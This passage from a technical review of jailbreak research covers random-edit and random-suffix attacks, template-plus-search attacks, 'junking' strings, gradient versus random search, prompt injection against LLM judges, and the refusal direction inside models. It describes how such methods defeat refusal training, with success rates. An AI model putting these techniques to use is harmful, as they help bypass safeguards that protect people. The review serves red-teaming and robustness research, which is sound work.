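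$$1-\text{ASR} = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta+N-1}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}\,d\theta} = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large $N$, the last fraction is close to $N^{-\alpha}$, so

$$1-\text{ASR} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

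We can also see this without the integrals. After $N$ attempts, the requests that have not yet succeeded are mostly those with a chance of success below about $1/N$. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests with a chance below $x$ is proportional to $x^{\alpha}$ when $x$ is small. Setting $x = 1/N$ gives $N^{-\alpha}$. The exponent therefore depends only on how many very hard requests there are, and a small $\alpha$ means there are many.

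Feng and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$ in a simulation. With these values the average request has a 9% chance of breaking on a single attempt, and the formula gives success rates of 73% after 100 attempts, 89% after 1,000 and 96% after 10,000. If every request had a 9% chance, 100 attempts would leave fewer than one in 10,000 unbroken.

When the success rate is close to 100%, $-\log(\text{ASR})$ and $1-\text{ASR}$ are nearly equal, and the formula becomes the law that Hughes and colleagues fitted, with $b=\alpha$. The two quantities differ more at lower rates, and at 41% $-\log(\text{ASR})$ is 0.89 while $1-\text{ASR}$ is 0.59. The Beta model therefore explains why a power law should appear at high success rates, but not why the fit also looks straight at lower ones.

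The practical benefit is cheaper testing. To predict success after $N$ attempts, Feng and colleagues make a smaller number $n$ of attempts at each request, estimate $\alpha$ from the number of successes on each, and scale the observed failures:

$$\widehat{\text{ASR}}_N = 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat{\alpha}}.$$

Predictions of the success rate at 1,000 attempts per request, based on only 100 attempts, had an average error of 1.66 percentage points in one summary of the results and 1.25 in another. A naive baseline was off by 12 points.

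They also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1 mini, a 2025 model, random character edits did worse on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, an optimised attack that trains a language model to write adversarial suffixes. By 15 attempts, the random edits did better.

Later work disputes the exact shape of the curve. The Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a crossover between slow, polynomial growth and exponential growth. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success does not follow a clean power law, and suggests that the exponential part comes from the datasets' limited size. Any finite set of requests includes a hardest one, and once there are enough attempts to break even that one, the remaining failures decline exponentially. The third row of the table above shows this pattern towards the end.

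The Beta model assumes that enough random variations would break every request, because a Beta distribution gives no share of requests a zero chance of success. It therefore can't be used to test whether that is true. A request with a 0.01% chance of success per attempt is also hard to distinguish from an impossible one in 100 attempts. A power law doesn't show that the edits matter either, since resending unchanged requests of unequal difficulty would produce the same kind of curve.

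### Adding a prefix

Random variation also works when combined with other attacks. Hughes and colleagues put a jailbreaking prefix before each request and applied the random edits to both. For the GPT and Gemini models, they found the prefix with a version of PAIR, in which GPT-4o rewrote it for up to 30 rounds until it worked on a batch of four requests. These prefixes did not work on Claude, so there they used many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, and shuffled 100 examples on each attempt.

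| Model | Random edits alone, 6,000 attempts | With prefix, 6,000 attempts | Attempts with prefix to match the first column |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.2% | 96.9% | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.2% | 89.2% | 218 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.9% | 93.7% | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44.7% | 56.6% | 353 |

The prefix reduced the number of attempts needed by a factor of 17 to 85. On Claude, combining the prefix with the edits broke more requests than using the two attacks separately. The prefix alone broke 6.3% of the requests, so the separate attacks would have broken at most 80.5% between them, even with no overlap.

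The experiment has no run that sends the prefix and the unedited request 6,000 times, so the large gains could come mainly from repeating a good prefix at temperature 1, with little help from the garbled letters. The results do show that choosing the surrounding text well helps as much as thousands of random attempts.

### Random suffixes that read as ordinary text

*Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes LIAR, an attack that adds random suffixes drawn from a language model but leaves the request itself intact, whereas Best-of-N alters the request's words. LIAR gives the request to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which continues the text by up to 30 tokens at temperature 1. It then sends the request and the continuation to the target model, and repeats the process with a new continuation until a reply is harmful. LIAR doesn't train GPT-2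 for the task and needs no probabilities from the target.

The tests used 104 AdvBench requests, and the targets included Vicuna, Llama 2 and Mistral models from 2023. Averaged over six models, the success rates in per cent were:

| Attack | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Preparation | Time per suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 86.4 | Not given | Not given | 1 minute | 15 minutes |
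| AdvPrompter | 46.0 | 73.4 | 87.0 | 22 hours | 0.13 seconds |
| LIAR | 32.7 | 60.0 | 79.5 | 37 seconds | 0.08 seconds |

One GCG suffix did better than 100 of LIAR's random continuations, but LIAR can generate 100 continuations in about eight seconds, and more than 10,000 in the time GCG takes to find one suffix. These times exclude how long the target model takes to reply, which matters more for LIAR because it needs up to 100 replies per request. An attacker with a powerful computer and an open model might still prefer GCG, while LIAR suits an attacker who can only send text.

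AdvPrompter also uses a language model to write suffixes, but first trains it on successful attacks. Its lead over LIAR shrinks from 13 points at one attempt to under 8 at 100, so repetition partly makes up for the lack of optimisation. The training may not explain the whole lead, since AdvPrompter writes its suffixes with Llama 2, a much more capable model than LIAR's GPT-2.

The difficulty of breaking a request varies here too. If every request had a 32.7% chance of breaking on each attempt, ten attempts would break 98% of requests, but LIAR broke only 60%. Part of this variation must come from differences between the six target models, whose results are averaged together.

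LIAR's results do not carry over to random gibberish. GPT-2 samples its continuations at random, without optimising them, but they usually make sense and relate to the request, so they can add context or change what the request asks for. Beetham and colleagues also don't compare LIAR with sending the plain request 100 times, which would be needed to tell how much the continuations contribute.

They do prove that LIAR approaches the best possible suffix writer as the number of attempts grows. Their bound on the remaining gap is

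$$\frac{\text{KL}(\rho^*, \rho_0)}{N-1},$$

where $\rho_0$ is GPT-2's distribution over suffixes, $\rho^*$ is that of the best suffix writer, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two differ. The gap concerns the score that the attack tries to maximise, which is not the success rate itself. The guarantee is also weakest where optimisation would help most. If the best suffixes are strings that GPT-2 would almost never write, the divergence is large, and the bound promises little until $N$ is large too.

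## Random search guided by the model's own probabilities

Random search keeps the random changes that raise the model's probability of producing a target output and builds on them, so it is an optimisation method even though it uses no gradients. Best-of-N and LIAR don't use failed attempts to improve later ones.

Random search needs far fewer tries when it keeps partial progress. Suppose a suffix works only after 20 separate improvements, and one random change in 200 supplies the next improvement. A search that keeps each improvement needs about $20 \times 200 = 4{,}000$ tries. An attacker who draws all 20 at once has a chance of one in $200^{20}$, or about one in $10^{46}$, on each try. Other suffixes may also work, which would improve the odds of a blind draw, but a successful search doesn't show by how much.

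### What the template, the search and the starting suffix contribute

Andriushchenko and colleagues combine a prompt template, random search and what they call self-transfer. The template is long and hand-written, and it surrounds the request with rules for the reply, including how it should begin. They refined these rules one by one on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They use random search to find a suffix that makes an agreeable first word more likely. With self-transfer, they start that search from a suffix that already worked on an easier request.

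They tested 50 AdvBench requests and counted a success only when GPT-4 rated the reply 10 out of 10. Their ablations give these success rates, in per cent:

| Model | Template alone | With random search | With search and a reused starting suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Llama 2 13B and 70B | 0 | Not given | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 7B | 20 | 84 | 100 |
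| Mistral 7B | 70 | 100 | Not given |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90 | 100 | Not given |
| Vicuna 13B | 98 | 100 | Not given |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28 | Not given | 96 |
| GPT-4o, customised template | 72 | Not given | 100 |
| R2D2, standard template | 8 | Not given | 12 |
| R2D2, template with a worked example | 90 | 100 | Not given |

The 100% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore involved no search, and the search added one success out of 50 requests on Vicuna and five on Phi-3. On Llama 3, however, the template succeeded on no requests until the search supplied a suffix. On Llama 2 7B, the search succeeded on half of the requests, and the other half also needed a good starting point.

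A reused starting suffix comes from an earlier search on an easier request. With this head start, most requests needed fewer than 200 rounds. That count is low partly because it excludes the many rounds used in the earlier search.

The template matters even where the search looks decisive. On GPT-4o, the standard template had a 0% success rate, and adding the search barely helped. The rate reached 72% only after Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote the template for that model, guided by its log-probabilities on one example. They never ran the search without a template, so the gain of 100 percentage points on Llama 3 came from searching within a prompt that already pushes the model towards compliance.

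Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) tested the template on a newer model, Google's Gemma 3 12B (2025), in *TROPT*, a software framework for comparing such searches. They optimised suffixes for the model and tried each one on 100 new requests. Every suffix optimised inside the template scored above 60% on average, higher than with any other single enhancement they tested. They also ran the template with a row of exclamation marks as the suffix, and concluded that the success came mainly from the template.

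Anthropic did not provide log-probabilities for its models, so Andriushchenko and colleagues could not run the search on them. On most Claude models they reached 100% success without any search, using the template and a prefilled opening. They also tried a suffix found on GPT-4. With the whole template in the user's message and one attempt per request, the suffix raised success from 2% to 86% on Claude 3 Sonnet and from 14% to 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Claude 3 Opus stayed at 0%. When part of the template moved to the system prompt, success on the older Claude Instant 1.2 was lower with the suffix (40%) than without it (70%). The ablations include no random string of the same length, so we can't tell how much of the gain on the Sonnet models depends on the exact tokens.

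A high probability for the target first word doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. On Gemma 7B with 1,000 rounds, suffixes of about 25 tokens worked best. Suffixes of 60 tokens had the lowest success rate, although they did not have the lowest probability of the target word. Very long suffixes often led the model to answer an unrelated request.

The choice of judge changes the main results only a little, with some exceptions. On nine open models and GPT-3.5, attack success rates were 90% to 98% under a keyword rule and 86% to 98% under the classifier Llama Guard 2. However, Claude 2.1 sometimes returned the template's outline with the blanks unfilled, and GPT-4 rated such replies 10 out of 10. On Llama 2 7B, the template with a worked example, combined with search and a reused suffix, had a success rate of 76% with GPT-4 as the judge but only 16% under the keyword rule.

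### Searching without a request

Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, removed both the template and the request. They searched for a string of tokens that, as the user's entire message, makes the model begin a harmful answer, and called this "junking". The exercise is diagnostic, since an attacker who can read the model's probabilities has easier options.

The experiment used four open models from 2023 and 2024 and 50 target openings from AdvBench. Each search began with 100 exclamation marks and went through the positions in order. In each round, it drew five replacement tokens for one position uniformly from the vocabulary and computed the GCG-style loss on the target opening for each. It kept the best replacement if it lowered the loss. Each search was limited to 100,000 evaluations, which allowed 20,000 rounds, or 200 per position.

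The models generated their replies with greedy decoding. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, rated the replies produced during the search for harm and for coherence with the target. A target counted as a success only if one reply scored 10 out of 10 on both.

| Model | Success rate | Evaluations needed, mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 52% | 49,182 | 34,573 |
| Llama 2 7B | 62% | 33,536 | 33,548 |
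| Qwen2.5 7B | 64% | 38,229 | 32,729 |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 18,272 | 28,374 |

With 50 targets per model, the first three rates are too close to rank. The large standard deviations show that some targets took far longer than others. The standard for each reply is strict, but each run is scored by its best reply, so the judge has many chances to overrate one.

The search works because many small gains could add up. Replacing a single token usually changed the loss only slightly, so the effect didn't depend on any one token. Longer strings also helped, and Rando and Vaiter settled on 100 tokens after trying lengths from 10 to 200. That is about four times the length of the suffixes that Andriushchenko and colleagues used. Some strings succeeded well before the search had finished. In two published examples on Llama 2, the loss had fallen by only about a fifth when the reply received the highest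 score.

Rando and Vaiter conclude that junking is harder than finding a suffix for a meaningful prompt, which fits the small number of rounds that most template attacks needed. The success rates on Gemma also fit, with junking solving 52% of the targets and the template with random search solving 84% of the corresponding requests. On Llama 2 7B, however, junking solved 62%, while the template with random search solved 50% when it had no reused suffix. The two studies differ in budget, judge and string length, and Andriushchenko and colleagues also gave Llama 2 a safety-focused system prompt, so neither gap shows the effect of meaningful text alone.

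### Natural backdoors, or a search that can force many outputs?

A backdoor is normally a trigger that someone plants in a model during training. Rando and Vaiter suggest that their strings are "natural backdoors", triggers that emerged from ordinary training. Their main evidence is that a simple search can find the strings and that the models assign them extremely low probability. A more mundane explanation is that a long enough input lets a search force many different outputs, harmful or not.

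The improbability does little to decide between these explanations. Rando and Vaiter measure it with perplexity, which for a string of $n$ tokens is

$$\text{ppl}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

The junk strings had much higher perplexity than ordinary conversations of similar length, with a clear separation between the two groups. But nearly any string of random tokens would. If the next token is drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, to which the model gives probabilities $p_v$, the average contribution to the log-perplexity is

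$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}(-\log p_v) \ge \log V,$$

with equality only if the model considers all tokens equally likely. A typical random string therefore has a perplexity of at least about 32,000 on Llama 2, whether or not it triggers anything. The search drew its replacements uniformly, so high perplexity is what one would expect from the method. It does make the strings easy to filter out.

A better test is whether harmful outputs are easier to force than others. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) used gradient-guided searches for gibberish that makes models produce specific texts, and found harmful texts no harder to force than benign ones. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent designed search algorithms to make models output ten randomly chosen tokens, using a 15-token input and no request. On Qwen2.5 7B, the best training loss was 0.12, which by the paper's definition gives the whole sequence a probability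 of about 89%. Training would not be expected to create a trigger for random tokens, so the power of the search is the simpler explanation. Because these searches used gradients and had different budgets, the cleanest test would be to run the junking search on harmless openings with the same models and budget.

The strings also have more meaning than they appear to. The one that made Mistral write a phishing email contained "emails" and a fragment of "login", and three published strings for Llama 2 contained "Sure", the first word of the target. *Talking Nonsense* found similar associations, such as "wiki" in gibberish that produces Wikipedia text. The target opening names the harmful task, so the search can rebuild part of the missing request from related words. Rando and Vaiter remark that some strings seem to work like a jailbreak template.

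Planted backdoors are harder to find by random search. In a 2024 competition, teams looked for triggers hidden in five copies of Llama 2 7B that would make the models give harmful answers to any request. Andriushchenko and colleagues won with random search, but found it very inefficient over the full vocabulary of 32,001 tokens. They therefore first compared the models' token vectors to find tokens that training had changed unusually, which left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. The junking search produced a separate string for each target without narrowing the candidates this way. This fits a model in which many strings can produce each output better than one with a few hidden triggers.

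The finding still matters for safety because the models often carried on with a full answer once a junk string had produced the harmful opening. Their refusal training therefore did not protect them on inputs this far from ordinary text. Calling the weakness a "backdoor" also implies something about its origin, which the experiment doesn't support. Rando and Vaiter did not test larger or proprietary models.

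### Random proposals compared with gradients

If random proposals work this well, what does the gradient in GCG contribute? Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods at equal computation on four open models, including Qwen3 8B (2025) and Gemma 4 26B (2026). Each method attacked 15 harmful requests with three random seeds, using roughly as much computation as one original GCG run. They ranked the methods by the lowest loss reached, and this ranking closely matched the ranking by harmfulness of the replies.

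The most useful comparison is between PAL, a modified GCG, and RAL, which replaces PAL's gradient with random numbers. PAL came first with an average rank of about 3, while GCG averaged about 4.5 and RAL about 5. Differences of more than 1.48 are statistically significant, so RAL was worse than PAL but comparable to GCG. The gradient therefore helps, but a well-tuned search without it can match GCG, the standard method that uses it. PAL also tested 128 candidates per step and RAL only 32, so the gradient may not account for the whole gap between them.

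*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared random and gradient-guided proposals in attacks on Llama 3 8B behind a filter that blocks high-perplexity prompts. The attacks used 50 AdvBench requests, 100 steps and up to 512 candidates per step. Random proposals succeeded on 88.0% of requests and gradient-guided ones on 42.7%, as judged by a rule that looks for refusals. The filter may partly explain the gap, because gradients are unreliable when a defence makes abrupt decisions.

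The size of that gap is uncertain. The three gradient-guided runs scored 42%, 82% and 4%, while the random ones all scored between 86% and 90%. Each run reused its suffix from one request to the next, so its 50 results are not independent, and a bad stretch could cause many of them to fail. Reusing suffixes had a larger effect than the choice of proposals. Without reuse, success with random proposals fell from 88.0% to 36.0%, which is consistent with the large benefit of reuse on Llama 2.

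Two features of GCG explain why a gradient is worth less than one might expect. First, its estimate is crude. If $e_u$ and $e_v$ are the vectors for the current token and its replacement, the predicted change in loss is

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \nabla\mathcal{L}^{\top}(e_v-e_u) = \|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|\,\|e_v-e_u\|\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradient and the step. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that this product mixes direction with distance. With a gradient of length 1, a token 4 units away in a poor direction ($\cos\varphi=-0.3$) gets a predicted change of −1.2. A token 1 unit away in nearly the ideal direction ($\cos\varphi=-0.9$) gets only −0.9. GCG prefers the distant token, although a linear estimate is least trustworthy over long distances.

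Second, the attack chooses each swap by its measured loss, so a bad shortlist wastes tests but doesn't force a bad swap. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) relies on this to replace GCG's exact gradient with a prediction that needs less compute.

Dropping the gradient saves little computation. A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, so computing the gradient adds the equivalent of about three forward passes to a GCG step that already runs 512 to test candidates. The practical advantages of random proposals are that they use less memory and can attack a service that reveals probabilities but not weights. Those probabilities can be noisy. OpenAI's service returned different log-probabilities for identical queries at temperature zero with a fixed seed, so a search could keep a change that scored well only because of noise.

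Both kinds of search take far more computation than sampling a few replies. According to Beyer and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1 8B, one GCG step takes $3.3\times10^{14}$ operations, while reading a new prompt and writing a 256-token reply takes about $7\times10^{12}$. A 500-step GCG run therefore takes as much computation as sampling about 23,600 replies to new random variations of the prompt, not counting the judge. That is more than twice the 10,000 that Hughes and colleagues allowed per request.

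### The odds for a single random string

None of these success rates estimates how often a single randomly drawn string works. The junking data suggest that working strings are rare, at least for forcing a particular opening without a request. The average loss took about 10,000 rounds, or 50,000 evaluated strings, to approach zero. The search would have kept any earlier candidate that made the target nearly certain, so for a typical target it probably tested no such candidate before then. This is only indirect evidence about independent draws, however, because the candidates were close variations on one string.

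A random suffix is more likely to work after a real request, because the request already supplies the topic and the suffix only has to prevent a refusal. The junking results don't show how often a random suffix does this, and neither would a test inside a strong template. On Vicuna 13B, the template alone scored 98%, so almost any harmless string in the suffix position would appear to be a successful jailbreak. Measuring the effect of the string itself requires independent draws without feedback, as in the RandomToken baseline of *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*.

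## Random suffixes as a control for optimised ones

Adding ten odd tokens to a prompt makes it longer and less like ordinary text, which could affect a model whatever the tokens are. A random suffix of the same length has these effects too, but its tokens weren't chosen by a search. Comparing it with an optimised suffix therefore shows what the search contributes, as long as both methods get the same number of attempts.

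### RandomToken and GCG on classifiers

*Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), later retitled *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, compared RandomToken with GCG on Pythia, a family of open models from 2023 with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All Pythia models learned from the same data in the same way, so differences between them mostly reflect size. The researchers trained each model separately on six tasks as a classifier that chooses between two labels. In two tasks, the model classifies ordinary text, deciding whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive. In two more, it picks which of two conversations has the more helpful or the more harmless assistant. In the last two, which are artificial, it decides whether two passwords match or which of two words is longer.

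None of these tasks involves refusing a request, not even the one about harmlessness. An attack succeeds when adding the suffix changes the classifier's label for an example from correct to wrong.

Both methods append ten tokens. RandomToken draws all ten afresh in each round and stops at the first wrong label, while GCG keeps improving one suffix. RandomToken had 1,280 rounds on every task, and GCG had ten on the spam, review and password tasks and two on the other three. Each GCG round tests 128 candidates, so ten rounds also test 1,280. If computing the gradient adds the equivalent of three forward passes per round, GCG used about 1,310 passes in ten rounds, almost the same as RandomToken. On the tasks where GCG had two rounds, RandomToken had about five times as many passes.

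On the film reviews, GCG's success rate fell from 99% on the smallest classifier to 15% on the largest. The trend with size was noisy, and on spam a classifier with over 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to fool. RandomToken's results were similarly uneven, but Howe and colleagues plot its success rates without giving the figures, so the gap between the methods is hard to quantify. They chose the budgets to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%. Random tokens must therefore have fooled the classifiers on some examples, and on three tasks GCG needed only a fifth of RandomToken's budget to reach success rates between those extremes.

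Working suffixes could be rare even if RandomToken had a high success rate. If there is a 50% chance that at least one of 1,280 draws fools a classifier on a given example, each draw has about a one in 1,850 chance of doing so.

These results may also overstate how well random suffixes would work as jailbreaks. A classifier has only two answers, so any disturbance that flips a close case counts as a success. Many cases were probably close on the helpfulness and harmlessness tasks, where no model's accuracy reached 75% even without an attack. A jailbreak has to prevent a refusal and leave the model able to write a relevant answer. The later version of the paper adds a refusal task, with StrongREJECT requests and Qwen2.5 models from 2024, and reports GCG results for it but none for RandomToken.

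### Training against random suffixes

If random and optimised suffixes exploited the same weakness, training a model to withstand one kind should help against the other. Howe and colleagues tested this by adding successful and unsuccessful attacks, with correct labels, to the training data. Training on GCG suffixes cut GCG's success on film reviews from 95% to 2%. Training on random suffixes helped much less, and across two tasks GCG still succeeded at least half the time on every model but one.

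This suggests that the two kinds of suffix work differently, but the random suffixes may have been too weak for training on them to have much effect. In the later version, RandomToken had 1,024 draws per example early in training and 2,048 by the end, while GCG went from 8 rounds (1,024 candidates) to 64 (8,192 candidates). The versions of the paper also differ on which models benefit from training on random suffixes. In the earliest, only the larger models gained protection against GCG, while in the latest, smaller models gained more.

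R2D2's resistance to long random suffixes doesn't settle the matter either, because the model refused harmless prompts with such suffixes too.

### Two controls from attacks on judges

Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, used random suffixes as a control in a different setting. A judge model reads a question and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The attacker appends a suffix $\delta$ to answer B and wants the verdict to change to B. In the strongest attack, GCG looks for the suffix that maximises

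$$P(\text{B} \mid x, a, b\oplus\delta) - P(\text{A} \mid x, a, b\oplus\delta),$$

where $x$ is the question, $a$ and $b$ are the answers, and $b\oplus\delta$ is answer B with the suffix attached. A second attack uses GCG to make the judge's written explanation more favourable to B. The judges were two open models with 3 billion parameters each. The table shows how often the verdict changed, in per cent.

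| Text added to answer B | Qwen2.5 3B | Falcon3 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random text of the same length | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Optimised suffix with its tokens shuffled | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| A hand-written appeal to choose B | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| GCG suffix aimed at the explanation | 15.2 | 16.7 |
| GCG suffix aimed at the verdict | 31.2 | 32.4 |

The random control shows that adding text of this length isn't usually enough to change the verdict. It doesn't rule out success by repeated guessing, because it matches the length of an optimised suffix but not the number of attempts that went into finding it. If the control used one random text per comparison, and every comparison had the same 1.2% chance of changing per text, trying 31 texts on each comparison would reach the 31.2% of the best attack on Qwen. Real comparisons differ in difficulty, so it would probably take more.

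Shuffling an optimised suffix tests whether its effect depends on the order of its tokens or only on which tokens it contains. Shuffling removed at least nine-tenths of the best attack's successes. A suffix that worked only because it contained suggestive words, such as the "Sure" and other target-related words in the junk strings found by Rando and Vaiter, would have kept most of its effect. Shuffled suffixes still did slightly better than random text, which suggests that the choice of tokens has some effect by itself, though with rates this low the difference could also be noise.

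Shuffling the optimised suffix is a stricter control than using a random one because it keeps every unusual token. But it also breaks up readable phrases and words that span several tokens, so it can't show whether the original order mattered because it formed a hidden instruction or for some reason people can't recognise.

These attacks are not jailbreaks, because the judge has to name a winner anyway and there is no refusal to overcome. The 1.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often random suffixes jailbreak a model. The same shuffling test would be easy to run on GCG jailbreaks. It would complement the pruning test by Mu and colleagues, who found that most positions in a GCG suffix contribute but did not test whether the order of the tokens matters.

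### The refusal direction

Success rates show whether a suffix works, but not what it changes inside the model. Much of the research on this question relies on a measurement from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. A language model processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, which each layer reads and adds to. The experimenters recorded these vectors for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the template tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. For each layer and each of these tokens, they subtracted one average from the other:

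$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

This gives many candidate vectors. They tested these on separate instructions and kept the one that best turned refusal off when removed and on when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour little. Scaled to length 1, this vector is the refusal direction $\hat{r}$, which Huang and colleagues later included in the IRIS loss.

To remove the direction from a vector $x$, one subtracts the part of $x$ that points along it:

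$$x' = x - (\hat{r}^{\top}x)\,\hat{r}.$$

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the refusal direction is (1, 0). A vector (3, 4) has a refusal component of 3, and removing it leaves (0, 4).

Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and token in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. This largely stopped the models from refusing 100 harmful instructions, nearly all of which they had refused before. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions, such as a request to list the health benefits of yoga. The direction therefore helps cause refusal and is not merely correlated with it.

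For an attacker who has the weights, removing one direction can work as well as searching for a suffix. Altering Qwen 7B's weights so that it could no longer write to the refusal direction made it comply with 79.2% of HarmBench requests, compared with 79.5% for GCG, which optimises a suffix for each request. On Llama 2 7B with its default system prompt, removing the direction reached 22.6% and GCG reached 34.5%. Without that prompt, removing the direction reached 79.9%.

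Arditi and colleagues note that the direction may represent something like harm or danger rather than refusal itself. *WRDO* (2026) points out that the direction is also an average over very different requests, including disinformation, malware and privacy violations, and tries weighting the directions of individual prompts instead.

### What the two kinds of suffix do to it

Arditi and colleagues then compared random and optimised suffixes in Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small model from 2023. They selected 128 harmful instructions that the model refuses, and ran each one alone, with an optimised suffix, and with a newly drawn random suffix of the same length. As a reference they ran 128 harmless instructions. In each case they measured how closely the vector at the last token before the reply aligned with the refusal direction, using cosine similarity:

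$$\cos(x,\hat{r}) = \frac{\hat{r}^{\top}x}{\|x\|}.$$

Alignment was very high for the harmful instructions alone and stayed high with random suffixes. With the optimised suffix, it fell to about the level of the harmless instructions. Adding text of that length was therefore not enough to cause the drop.

Cosine similarity can fall without the refusal component shrinking. In the two-number example, (3, 4) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the refusal direction and (3, 12) has only 0.24, although the refusal component is 3 in both. A second measurement addresses much of this concern. The experimenters found the eight attention heads (units that each move information between tokens) that added most to the refusal direction on harmful instructions. These heads added much less to it when the optimised suffix was present. They normally attend to the instruction, but the optimised suffix shifted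 their attention to itself. Random suffixes did not shift their attention in the same way.

These results come from one suffix on one small model, a limit that Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison also confounds how the suffixes were found with whether they succeed. The optimised suffix was chosen because it works, while the random suffixes were drawn without regard to whether they worked and were applied to instructions that the model refuses. If refusal depends on this direction, any set of mostly successful suffixes should align with it less than a set of mostly failed ones, even without optimisation.

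Later studies cover many more optimised suffixes. Ball and colleagues found that strong suffixes weaken the refusal signal, which they measured in four models, each at the layer where the refusal direction had the most effect on behaviour. Other researchers have used this measurement as the search objective. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) optimises suffixes to bypass refusal directions and reports results that support Arditi and colleagues' account. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses a variant of GCG to find suffixes that push the model's activity against refusal. Across four models, including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 1.7B (2025), prompts with these suffixes produced jailbreaks more often than prompts with no suffix.

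The second result is fairly weak. The test used 22 harmful prompts, and the rate without a suffix was between 4.5% and 13.6%, or one to three prompts. The same method was much better at making models write German. A comparison with no suffix also does not show how much any added text would have achieved. Random suffixes of the same length would show this.

### Attention just before the reply

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied the shift of attention on a much larger scale. They used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, a 2024 Google model, and optimised each one for a single request. Combining the suffixes with 741 harmful instructions gave nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.65 counted as a success.

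Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Huang and colleagues had found the same pattern with 50 suffixes, a few of which were far stronger than the rest.

#### Blocking and restoring the effect

A suffix can influence the reply in two ways. The template tokens just before the reply can attend to the suffix and carry information from it to the reply, or the reply tokens can attend to the suffix directly. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked one path at a time by setting the relevant attention to zero in every layer. Blocking the path to the template tokens almost always made the jailbreak fail, whereas blocking any other path did so only occasionally.

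A suffix evidently does more than produce the opening that GCG optimises for. To test whether the template tokens matter only because they let the model start its reply with a word like "Sure", the experimenters wrote an affirmative opening for the model and repeated the test. For most suffixes, blocking the path still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks. The prewritten openings were also more effective with GCG suffixes than with a row of exclamation marks.

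The experimenters also ran a reverse test to see whether the same path is enough to cause a jailbreak. They paired 300 failed prompts, which had either random or GCG suffixes, with successful prompts for the same instruction. They then copied what attention had added at the template tokens from the successful prompt into the failed one, without changing the failed prompt's text. The model complied in most cases, so the effect of a good suffix is mostly present in these few tokens before the model writes anything. This also fits the finding by Lin and colleagues that a single space could break Vicuna's refusals at the end of the template, but not next to the request.

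#### How strongly a suffix dominates

To compare suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured what share of the attention output at the last template token comes from each part of the prompt. If token $i$ contributes the vector $y_i$ in a given layer, and $y$ is the sum of all contributions, then the dominance of a group of tokens $T$ is

$$D_T = \frac{\left(\sum_{i\in T} y_i\right)^{\top} y}{\|y\|^2}.$$

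The shares add up to 1. For example, if the suffix contributes (3, 1) and everything else contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0). The suffix's dominance is then 12/16, or 0.75.

They tested six kinds of suffix on 30 harmful instructions: GCG suffixes, random characters or words, irrelevant sentences, style instructions, forceful requests for a harmless opening, and a hand-written jailbreak. GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as any other kind and largely suppressed the contribution of the harmful instruction. A random suffix therefore leaves the instruction much more influence over how the reply begins than a GCG suffix does, as Arditi and colleagues had found with one suffix.

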